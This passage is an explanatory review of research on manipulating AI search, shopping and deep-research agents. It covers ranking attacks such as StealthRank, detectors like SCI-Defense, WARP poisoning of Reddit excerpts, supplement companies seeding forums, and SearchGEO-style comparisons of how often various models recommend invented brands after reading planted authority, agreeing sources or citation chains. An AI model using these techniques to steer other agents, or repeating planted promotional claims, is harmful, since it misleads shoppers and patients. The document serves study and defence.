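StealthRank, a method Tang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a model's parameters to generate text that raises a product's rank while staying fluent and avoiding obvious sales language. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation program, a little over two places in a list of ten. When Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts under their shared test, the average gain was 0.05, or about half a place. The two programs differ in how they format the prompt, word the shopper's request and order the products, and the researchers didn't separate the effects of these differences.

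The strongest method in the shared test, which could repeatedly query the ranker in use, gained 0.18 and moved 24% of its targets to first place. Methods with access to the model's parameters, but not to the platform's prompt, gained at most 0.03 on the same ranker. Simple rewrites by a language model without access to the ranker gained up to 0.13. Keeping the model secret therefore gives a platform little protection if sellers can keep testing new wordings on it.

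### A detector that looks for persuasion

The most effective defences for document stores check whether passages agree. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, note that it is unclear how to apply such defences to a choice between competing products. Each listing recommends its own product, so listings don't agree the way honest pages about a museum's opening time do.

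Yu and colleagues instead examine each listing for signs that its author is trying to win an argument. Their detector, SCI-Defense, has a language model score the text from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

- **Authority:** piled-up certifications or expert endorsements.
- **Social proof:** inflated user numbers, or claims that everyone is buying the product.
- **Scarcity and urgency:** pressure to buy before stock or time runs out.
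- **Comparative claims:** attacks on rival products.
- **Narrative purposiveness:** a story or chain of reasoning that leads the reader to choose the product.

The instructions to the scoring model include acceptable examples, such as a single safety certification or a plain star rating, that should score low. If $s_j$ is the score for device *j*, $w_j$ its weight and *m* the highest of the five scores, the overall score is

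$$S=\max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j s_j,\;b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=\begin{cases}0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)& m\ge 0.65\\ 0 & m<0.65\end{cases}$$

The system flags a listing when *S* is at least 0.55. It flagged the engine hose, which scored 0.9 for its narrative and 0.8 for its comparisons, giving a *b*(*m*) of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.65. Because the scoring model gives scores in steps of 0.1, a listing is in effect flagged when its strongest device reaches 0.8. Two smaller checks test for unnatural strings of text and for listings stuffed with search terms. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

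SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the analysis-style attacks and 96.2% of the review-style ones, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. It worked much better on Amazon listings, where it caught 97.5% and 100% of the two styles respectively, than on web passages, where it caught 50.0% and 77.1%. The attacks on web passages scored lower on the five devices because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

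Length alone would have identified most of the attacks. The median attacked listing had 4,444 characters and the median honest one 1,240. A filter that flagged anything over 3,437 characters caught 87% and 80% of the two kinds of attack, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. Kumar and Sahaym found similar giveaways in tests of filters for document stores. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of honest listings, the length filter did no better than chance. SCI-Defense still tended to score the attacks higher than honest text, but few reached its threshold. The shortened attacks were also much weaker, reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%.

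SCI-Defense scores text for certain kinds of persuasion, so it often misses manipulation that uses little of them. It caught all 120 texts with invented expert support and all 120 with fake popularity, but only 1 of 120 that listed every conceivable use for a product. It flagged about 2% of rewrites that only made the text sound more confident and 3% of those that added statistics. Most of the methods it missed barely changed the ranking, so missing them did limited harm. The exception was text stuffed with search terms, which raised the target's rank in 37% of queries and escaped detection three quarters of the time.

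The detector's results also depend on what the scoring model is asked to look for. The persuasion score flagged none of the 1,776 texts released with StealthRank, because they contain no argument. Nimase and colleagues asked a model more broadly whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system, and it flagged every StealthRank text they generated. But the same model flagged only 10% of confident-sounding rewrites and 31% of rewrites that combined several styles, with a false-positive rate of 6%.

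Three of the four researchers behind SCI-Defense also developed CORE, so they mainly tested the detector on an attack they knew well. One of them is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the detector. Nobody has published a full test against sellers who know the five devices and write to avoid them.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a site has 10,000 listings and 1% of them are manipulated. SCI-Defense catches an average of 92.9% of manipulated listings across the two kinds of attack, which here is about 93 of 100. It also flags 1.2% of the 9,900 honest listings, or about 119, so fewer than half of the 212 flags are correct.

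In general, if a share *π* of listings is manipulated, the detector catches a share *r* of those, and its false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of listings manipulated | Manipulated listings caught | Honest listings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 120 of 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 93 of 100 | 119 of 9,900 | 44% |
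| 10% | 929 of 1,000 | 108 of 9,000 | 90% |

With these error rates, most flags are wrong if less than about 1.3% of listings are manipulated. None of these studies measured the actual share, which may differ greatly between categories. A platform could estimate it by having people check a random sample of listings.

An honest seller whose listing is wrongly flagged drops to the bottom of the results, where few shoppers look. Treating every listing the same way can also hurt honest sellers. In a test on 240 attacks, paraphrasing every listing or cutting it to 500 characters blocked about as many successful attacks as SCI-Defense did, but pushed 4.0% to 4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense. These methods also don't identify manipulated listings for the platform to investigate or produce a decision that displaced sellers can challenge.

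A seller who appeals against a SCI-Defense flag can at least learn which device triggered it. The flag identifies strongly persuasive text, which may still be true. A maker of safety equipment may have good reason to list several certifications, for example. When Yu and colleagues removed authority from the five devices, the false-positive rate fell from 1.2% to 0.5%, and the detector caught just as many CORE attacks. In the example with 10,000 listings, about 50 honest sellers would be flagged instead of 119. The researchers kept authority because they expect it to help against invented endorsements, but they didn't measure how much it helps.

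Rerunning the detector would be a poor appeal process because it gives nearly the same scores each time. But rewording the scoring model's instructions can change the result. Across five scorings, some with reworded instructions, only 72% of texts got the same decision every time. A borderline seller's place in the ranking may therefore depend on how an engineer phrased a prompt. A human reviewer could check whether the certifications exist, which the detector does not do.

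Thresholds also have to suit the products. Nimase and colleagues used four collections to set a threshold that would flag 5% of unaltered descriptions, but in a fifth collection it flagged 43%. A platform that opened a new category without rechecking its threshold could demote a large share of the honest sellers there.

### Why honest sellers may join in

Nestaas and colleagues tested manipulation on publicly available products, including the AI search tools Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They set up web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones from established brands. It recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when the page was honest and 59.4% when the page contained a prompt injection. The rate for the real cameras was 57.9%. The requests told the tool to look on the researchers' own site, so the test did not require getting a new page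 into the search results. Microsoft acknowledged the problem in 2024 and began adding protections, so the result may not hold for its current products.

The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of the sellers manipulated the search tool. An honest seller could improve its own chances by starting to manipulate the tool, no matter how many competitors already did. Yet when all four did it, each got fewer recommendations than when all were honest. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when it read several manipulated pages.

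This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects. With two sellers and invented numbers, the chance that the assistant recommends the first seller's product might be:

| | Rival is honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 60% | 20% |
| Seller manipulates | 80% | 40% |

Manipulating adds 20 percentage points in either column. If both sellers reason this way, both end up at 40% instead of 60%.

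Sellers meet repeatedly, which could help. If each stays honest only until the other manipulates, a seller has to weigh one good round against many bad ones. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to each round relative to the one before. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{60}{1-\delta}\ge 80+\frac{40\,\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if }\delta\ge\tfrac{1}{2}$$

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a richer version of this game and concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. The example shows how this can happen. If a defence halves the success rate, a lone manipulator expects 70% instead of 80%, but two manipulators expect 50% each instead of 40%. The gain from manipulating alone and the loss when both manipulate have both halved, so staying honest is still the better choice only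 if *δ* is at least one half.

A lower success rate does deter manipulation if manipulating costs more than the extra sales are worth. The same analysis suggests making manipulation more expensive and rewarding sellers for a long honest record. But writing a persuasive listing costs almost nothing, and a seller who can reopen under a new name has little reason to fear retaliation or protect a reputation.

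Punishing manipulation also requires defining it. Google's spam policy covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but sellers have long had good reason to describe a product in the words shoppers use. Nestaas and colleagues note that language models favour text that closely matches a request, so a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may rank well whether or not the claim is true. Identifying dishonest listings can therefore require checking their claims.

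The seller who benefits may not be the one responsible. In another test, text on one page got Bing Copilot to cite a different news site and ignore that site's competitors in up to 25% of attempts. In most of those cases, the answer never mentioned the page that contained the text. A platform that penalised whoever benefited would let sellers get their rivals demoted.

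## Deep-research agents: edited Reddit and Wikipedia pages

A seller who rewrites a product listing still needs a shopping assistant to shortlist it, whereas a comment on a popular Reddit thread benefits from the thread's existing search ranking. Deep-research agents often read such threads. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often, then tested how adding a short promotional passage affects the finished reports. Southern cited this Cornell Tech study when discussing Google's spam policy.

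### The same threads, question after question

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling Xfinity internet service, finding brunch in Detroit and choosing antivirus software, with 11 to 33 differently worded questions on each. They picked topics where people value community advice and where manipulation could be profitable or harmful, so their rates don't describe web research in general.

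All three agents searched Google through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini as their language model. STORM researches a question from three perspectives, in three rounds each. In Co-STORM, several agents discuss the question and save what they cite to a shared knowledge base. OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics, then for each section of the report gives the model only the three most similar chunks of text.

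| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | UGC share of those pages | Reddit's share of the UGC | UGC pages retrieved for two or more questions on a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 71% | 54 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 66% | 163 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 54% | 40 |

Wikipedia mattered much less than Reddit on these topics. Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora together supplied at most 9% of the user-generated pages, or less than 2% of everything the agents retrieved.

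A page is worth more to an attacker if it comes up for many questions. If *Q* is the set of questions on a topic and *R*(*q*) is the set of pages an agent retrieves for question *q*, the recurrence of a page *u* is the share of questions that bring it up:

$$\rho(u)=\frac{|\{q\in Q : u\in R(q)\}|}{|Q|}$$

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions on the same topic. For example, if five people ask about the best museums for children and an agent retrieves three pages for each question, any page it retrieves for two or more of those questions is recurring.

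| Question | Pages retrieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Forum thread, tourist office, museum website |
| 2 | Forum thread, local newspaper, travel blog |
| 3 | Tourist office, wiki article, hotel guide |
| 4 | Forum thread, tourist office, ticket reseller |
| 5 | Forum thread, wiki article, school website |

The forum thread has a recurrence of 4/5 = 0.8, the tourist office 0.6 and the wiki article 0.4. Only nine different pages fill the 15 places, and one comment on the forum thread could reach four of the five reports.

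Every agent in the study retrieved a recurring UGC page for at least 10 of the 11 topics. The highest recurrence given in the introduction is 48%, which fits a page that STORM retrieved for 16 of the 33 questions about Xfinity. But in the results, OmniThink retrieved the same product comparison video for all 11 questions on one topic.

Running many searches doesn't solve this problem, because an agent's searches are mostly variations on one question, and a search engine tends to return the same well-ranked pages for all of them. Extra searches also give any one page more chances to appear. If each search had a 20% chance of returning a certain thread, nine independent searches would return it at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87). Because an agent's searches are similar, the real figure would be between 20% and 87%. Even when the pages differ, they aren't independent sources if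 the same company wrote several of them.

### How far recurrence extends to commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues also put the 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. These products show only the pages that a report cites, which may be a small part of what the agent read. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated content (UGC). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 questions. Only three of the OpenAI agent's 748 citations (0.4%) were to UGC.

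OpenAI's low figure could mean that its agent seldom retrieves UGC, or that it reads such pages without citing them. The second would be less reassuring, since a page can influence a report that doesn't cite it. Both figures also describe older products, a Gemini preview from December 2025 and an OpenAI agent built on o4-mini.

A later experiment found very little repetition in a newer version of Google's agent. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave it the same cybersecurity question ten times and compared every pair of reports. They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

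$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The median similarity between two reports' citations was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports would share only about two pages, since 2 / (79 + 79 − 2) = 0.013.

A page can still recur in many reports when the overlap is this low. If the same two pages appeared in all ten reports and every other citation differed, the similarity would be 0.013 for every pair, yet an edit to either page could reach all ten. The subject probably matters too, since thousands of pages discuss cybersecurity but far fewer explain how to cancel one company's internet service.

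A page that recurs in one product's answers may also be absent from another's. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the citations in answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity. On the ten prompts with answers from all four, 92% to 99% of the pages each product cited appeared in none of the others' answers. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between STORM and Co-STORM, which shared 37 of 181 recurring UGC pages, but both agents used the same search service.

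### Promotional text on copies of real pages

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack they call WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning) without changing the live web. They built an emulator that sits between an agent and its search results. When an agent retrieved a chosen page, the emulator returned the page's real text plus about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. An agent whose searches didn't find the page saw no added text.

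In the main test, the agents saw only a search engine's excerpt from each page, typically about 25 words. They normally get only an excerpt from Reddit too, because it blocks the simple method they use to download pages. The table shows the results when the researchers altered one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
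| All reports that cited it | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| All reports that named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Of the runs that retrieved the page: cited it | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Of the runs that retrieved the page: named the product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known range, 38% to 51%, comes from the last row. It leaves out every run in which the agent never saw the altered page, as Southern correctly reported. Across all runs, the invented product appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. The name never appeared unless the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the overall rate is a simple product:

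$$\Pr(\text{mention})=\Pr(\text{exposure})\times\Pr(\text{mention}\mid\text{exposure})$$

Exposure here means retrieving the altered page. For Co-STORM, the calculation is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. For mentions, all three agents had a lower chance of repeating the name after retrieving the page than of retrieving the page in the first place. Co-STORM's mention rate was 31%. It would have risen to 51% if the agent had always retrieved the page, and to 61% if it had always repeated the name after retrieving it.

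Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and overall mentions to between 33% and 46%. But exposure was hard to predict from earlier runs. OmniThink had found the product comparison video for all 11 questions on its topic, but in the attack runs it never retrieved the altered page for that topic.

A second test gave the agents whole Reddit threads. The researchers added about 130 words of promotion to a typical thread of about 1,000 words. The added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it named the invented product. The comparable range for excerpts, also with three altered pages per topic, was 42% to 62%, so surrounding the promotion with genuine discussion reduced mentions only modestly. The overall mention rate with whole threads was 18% to 31%.

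Some inventions were much more convincing than others. Every STORM report that retrieved the altered page about alternatives to AAA, a roadside assistance club, named the invented service, but none that retrieved an altered page about cryptocurrencies named the invented coin. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a language model is less likely to accept an unknown currency than an unknown towing company. Many topics had only 11 questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

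The test conditions made the attack easier in several ways. In the excerpt test, the emulator always placed the promotion in the excerpt, but on the live web a search engine decides which part of a page to show. The researchers chose pages from records of what each agent had already retrieved, which an outsider wouldn't have, and wrote the promotional text with access to 80% of the topic's questions. They didn't measure how long such comments survive moderation or how soon search engines pick them up. However, they put the text in the least favourable position on the page, so a more prominent comment might have had more effect.

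They also did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have required publishing false recommendations on the live web, which they considered unethical. The live test by Liu and colleagues succeeded mostly on topics without competing pages, so it provides little evidence about whether a commercial research agent would add an invented restaurant to a list of real ones.

### Leaving out user-generated content

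The simplest defence is to block the platforms that the public can write on. Zhang and colleagues removed eight of them from Co-STORM's search results and ran all 176 questions again. This stopped text planted on those platforms from reaching the model. The agent didn't search for replacements, so it worked with fewer sources.

| Average per report | With UGC | Without UGC |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
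| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |

The quality score is the average of a language model's grades for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The researchers state that none of their defences stops the attack without making reports worse, but a loss of 0.04 points is weak evidence for this. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since people often go to Reddit for such detail. A fairer test would be to ask people who had cancelled Xfinity, for example, which version of the report would have helped them more.

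A blocklist can also miss sites where the public can post. Sample reports in the study cite Xfinity's own customer forum, which isn't one of the eight blocked platforms. The researchers tested blocking only on Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves fewer than six pages per question, so it might lose more from blocking.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

A more selective defence is to have a language model check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if only user-generated content were checked, and by 33% to 61% if every page were checked. They don't report how many planted texts such a check would catch, but SCI-Defense's weaker results on web passages suggest that it could miss many.

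They tested three perplexity-based detectors, which flag text that is hard to predict. On 300 excerpts with planted text and 300 without, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.68, only a little better than guessing. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, and so easier to predict, which means a standard filter would tend to remove genuine comments and keep the promotion.

The third approach is to examine the finished report. The researchers measured the embedding similarity between each manipulated report and a clean one on the same question. It averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. A filter for unusual reports would therefore have no basis for flagging the manipulated ones.

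This comparison slightly understates how unusual the manipulated reports are, because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions. Two clean reports on the same question would be a better baseline. Still, adding a single name changes a report's overall meaning very little, so a whole-report similarity score is a poor way to detect it.

Pykälä and Kaski's results suggest that comparing the names in repeated reports would produce many false alarms. Even when nobody had attacked the agent, two of their reports on the same question typically shared only about one in eight of their combined names, so it is normal for a name to appear in just one report. Checking whether a product exists would catch invented products like those in the Cornell Tech study, but not an undeserved recommendation of a real company.

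### Supplement companies on Reddit

Reddit moderators were already dealing with this problem in practice. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products were posting covertly so that AI chatbots would pick up their messages, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, published in June 2026. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote, meaning AI-engine optimisation, another name for GEO.

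Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some are approved medicines, but others that biohackers discuss have been tested only in animals. In PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), a moderator says teenagers hoping to grow taller also visit the community, and worries that AI answers could lead them to risky sellers. The moderators describe agencies that plan whole discussions around a brand and make them look spontaneous. Their account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers, but not of how often they succeed.

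Zhang and colleagues then used their emulator to estimate the effect such posts might have. They collected 460 questions from Reddit communities, mostly about compounds with little evidence of benefit, and tried to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The agent retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%). The fake compound appeared in the reports for 46 of those, or 10% of all the questions.

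The 10% counts every report that named the compound, including those that didn't clearly recommend it. In one report, for example, the agent wrote that some users had switched to it for better results. The rate may also be too high for supplement questions in general, because questions that began as Reddit posts are probably more likely than others to lead an agent back to Reddit. In the main experiment, the agents almost never retrieved an altered page for questions about muscle building or weight loss. Established health websites probably dominate those results, whereas a forum thread about an obscure peptide has little authoritative material to compete with.

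The moderators of r/biohackers now direct discussion of peptides and hormones into weekly threads. This lets them watch fewer places without banning the subject, but promotional comments in older threads may still reach AI systems. The moderators also worry about punishing honest members, since they often have to rely on their own sense of what a paid post looks like. Zhang pointed out in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that a forum can hardly forbid people from recommending a good restaurant.

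Reddit has a strong reason to help them, because company executives and outside studies rank it among the sources that chatbots cite most often, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's AI tools have cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly two million fake votes a day. Tousseyn's *Reddit GEO in 2026* (2026) describes, from the marketer's side, how Reddit deleted 240 posts and four communities that the AI-visibility company OtterlyAI had built for an experiment. None of these figures measures how many paid recommendations go unnoticed.

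Wikipedia's volunteers face a similar task, and they can miss false content for years. One editor of the Chinese edition wrote hundreds of fabricated articles about Russian history that went undetected for more than a decade, until 2022.

Triedman told 404 Media that research agents in effect rely on these volunteers to judge sources. Zhang said the agents treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website, and considers this mainly a problem for AI companies to fix. Giving official sources more weight might protect people who ask about medicines, but it would do little for someone looking for brunch in Detroit, because most of the evidence on restaurants is customers' opinions.

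## Search agents: a controlled comparison of 13 models

All three agents in the Cornell Tech study ran on the same language model, so the study can't show how much the choice of model matters. Other researchers have given many models the same search results, including the same planted pages, and compared the answers.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of this kind. It used 300 cases in five categories, including misinformation, advertising and prompt injection, and added one unreliable page after five real Google results. The highest attack success rate among 17 models was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in an agent that ran a single search. With the same model, the rate fell to 77.8% when the agent could search up to three times and 57.4% in a deep-research set-up. Later searches helped partly because they returned only real results, since the unreliable page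 was added only to the first search.

These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the bad page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The tested models also date from 2025. The differences between categories are more informative. Misinformation worked best on average, while GPT-5 with search tools resisted every prompt injection.

### Six kinds of planted material

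In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested separately the different ways a planted page can mislead. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. For each question they invented a brand to promote, such as a supplement for people with diabetes. Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and once with each of six kinds of planted material. Each model therefore had 308 cases, 264 of which included planted material.

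The agents' first search returned up to ten results from a stored copy of a real Google search. The planted material replaced the first result or the first three. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the invented brand, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor. With ordinary results, none of the 572 answers recommended it.

| What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models |
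|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent, hidden in a page | 0.3% |
| A false claim, hidden in the same way | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search excerpt only | 1.2% |
| One page that appears to come from an expert or institution | 14.2% |
| Three different sources that agree | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

A search agent can refuse commands it finds in a page, but it can't refuse evidence, because the user sent it to find evidence. The difference was clearest in Gemini 3 Flash. An instruction hidden in a page worked in 2.3% of cases, while a factual-sounding claim hidden in the same place worked in 18.2%.

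The test assumes that the planted pages already appear in the search results, so none of these figures is a success rate for the open web. This assumption is harder to meet for the kinds that worked best, because they need three pages in the results at once. If each page independently had a 20% chance of appearing, all three would appear only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But pages by one author on one topic would probably tend to appear or be missing together, so the chance of all three appearing could be much closer to 20%.

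### Differences between models

The overall rate for each model averages all six kinds of material, half of which hardly ever worked. The other three columns better show how each model handles false evidence.

| Model | Overall | Forged authority | Agreeing sources | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 7% | 9% | 23% |
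| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 14% | 30% | 41% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27% | 73% | 66% |

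In every family with more than one model, the smaller or cheaper models did worse. Someone who switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose protection against planted pages, and would see no warning in the product.

The two most resistant models seem to have resisted the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often described the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, averaging 1.4 searches per case to Claude's 2.3, and Chen and colleagues think it relied more on knowledge from its training. Searching more did not guarantee safety. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches and still endorsed the invented brand in 9.1% of attacks.

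All 264 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, but this doesn't prove the model is immune. Even if the attempts were fully independent, a true success rate of about 1% could produce that result. The test also used the same planted texts for every model, whereas a real attacker could keep rewriting a page until it worked. An automated attacker that did this in the SIREN experiment succeeded against the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

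GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the planted texts and judged the answers, which could have favoured it. Chen and colleagues checked this by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite some of the texts and judge a sample of the answers again. The two models agreed on every answer in the sample, and the rewritten texts changed at most one outcome.

Success rates also varied by subject. Averaged over all models and kinds of material, attacks succeeded in 22% of cases on consumer IT and 19% on law, but only 7% on health and 5% on finance. Models may have more reliable information about medicines and investment returns than about current password managers.

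### Agreement counts for more than rank

Chen and colleagues then varied the number and position of the planted results, using only Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source that supported the brand, 55% with two different sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single authoritative-looking source two or three times made almost no difference.

Counting agreement is sensible if the sources are independent. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 that an unfamiliar password manager deserves a recommendation, and a favourable review is three times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. After *m* independent reviews, the odds are

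$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times 3^{m}$$

Three independent reviews bring the odds to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If one reviewer wrote all three, they count as one review (*m* = 1) and the probability is 25%. If the seller wrote them, they should hardly count, because a seller praises its product whether or not it is good. Gemini 3 Flash apparently discounted copies of the same page but treated pages that merely looked different as separate evidence.

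Rank had no clear effect on the success rate. With three agreeing sources, the rate was 77% when they were at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. For the citation chain, it was 69%, 64% and 65%. Each figure comes from at most 44 questions, so the test could easily have missed a ten-point difference. But it would probably have revealed a steep decline like the one in people's attention as they read down a page of results.

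When an agent reads everything the search engine returns, the search engine selects the ten results and the model then selects which of them to rely on. The order of the ten has little effect on the model's selection. Moving a planted page from second place to eighth would protect a person who reads only the top few results, but the search engine can protect this agent only by leaving the page out. Rank still matters for agents that open only a few of the pages they find.

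Ignoring rank also discards information that a defence such as ReliabilityRAG uses. Trusting higher-ranked results more would have failed in SearchGEO's main test, where the planted pages started at the top, but it could help when planted pages rank near the bottom of the results.

### Answers that shift partway

A success rate treats an answer as safe if it stops short of recommending the brand, yet the planted material may still have changed it. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a judge score how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's aim. A score of 0 means no movement, 0.5 means the answer offers the brand as one option among the standard ones, and 1 means the brand has replaced them. They then subtracted the score of the same model's answer without planted material:

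$$\text{shift}=s_{\text{planted}}-s_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Of the 2,973 failed attacks, 183 (6%) shifted the answer by at least 0.3. The rate was 15.0% for the citation chain, 9.6% for forged authority and 8.8% for agreeing sources. Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation between runs, since hidden instructions almost never worked but still had a rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score on recommendations but still had eight such shifts.

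Asking a model to review its own answer might not reveal manipulation. On the consumer IT questions, an outside judge rated the credibility of successfully manipulated answers at 0.30 out of 1 on average, while the models that wrote them rated them at 0.61. On the other answers, the two ratings were close, at 0.75 and 0.80.

### Newer models and invented brands

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of ten models, most of them newer than Chen's. It describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which reporters invented a fitness tracker, spread fake reviews of it online and found that several chatbots recommended it. The paper's test used a closed collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 planted ones. Agents first saw only titles and chose which pages to open, as a person would.

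The false claim about each brand stayed the same, but the supporting material varied. The claim appeared without support on some pages, within a natural-looking guide or review on others, and with added ratings, certifications and user reports on the most elaborate. The table shows how often three of the models endorsed an invented brand after seeing it, with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about manipulation.

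| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 39% → 20% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% → 33% | 48% → 49% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% → 11% | 32% → 24% | 36% → 19% |

A newer Claude model endorsed fake brands in up to half of the runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none in SearchGEO. The tests use different questions, pages and search tools, and Bi and colleagues count even "worth considering" as an endorsement. But their test doesn't seem drastically harder overall. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the only model in both, endorsed the brand in 36% to 44% of runs in their test and in 23% to 61% of SearchGEO's cases with visible false evidence. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence that a developer's next model will do well on another.

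### Changing the basis of comparison

Luo and colleagues found a way to influence a recommendation without praising the product. In their shopping experiment, openly promoting the third-best product had barely worked, with or without an instruction to AI assistants. They then replaced the promotional pages with three that introduced an invented criterion for comparing products, on which the third-best product did well. That product became the top pick in 16% of reports with plenty of coverage and 28% with little. The best product, which the agents had always chosen without an attack, fell to 80% and 64%.

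The planted pages are the only evidence about an invented criterion because no genuine page discusses it, whereas every genuine page that recommends another product contradicts a claim that one product is the best. In 80% of the runs, the agent searched for the criterion by name, which brought in more of the planted material. The made-up concepts that spread through live AI search tools also had no genuine pages contradicting them.

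The criterion appeared in at least 96% of the reports, but the three models gave it very different weight. When there was little honest coverage, Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the product first in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the criterion in every report, but it usually didn't determine the ranking. All 3,520 runs in the experiment, including those that tested defences, used a small artificial collection and a simple agent, so the percentages don't apply to commercial products.

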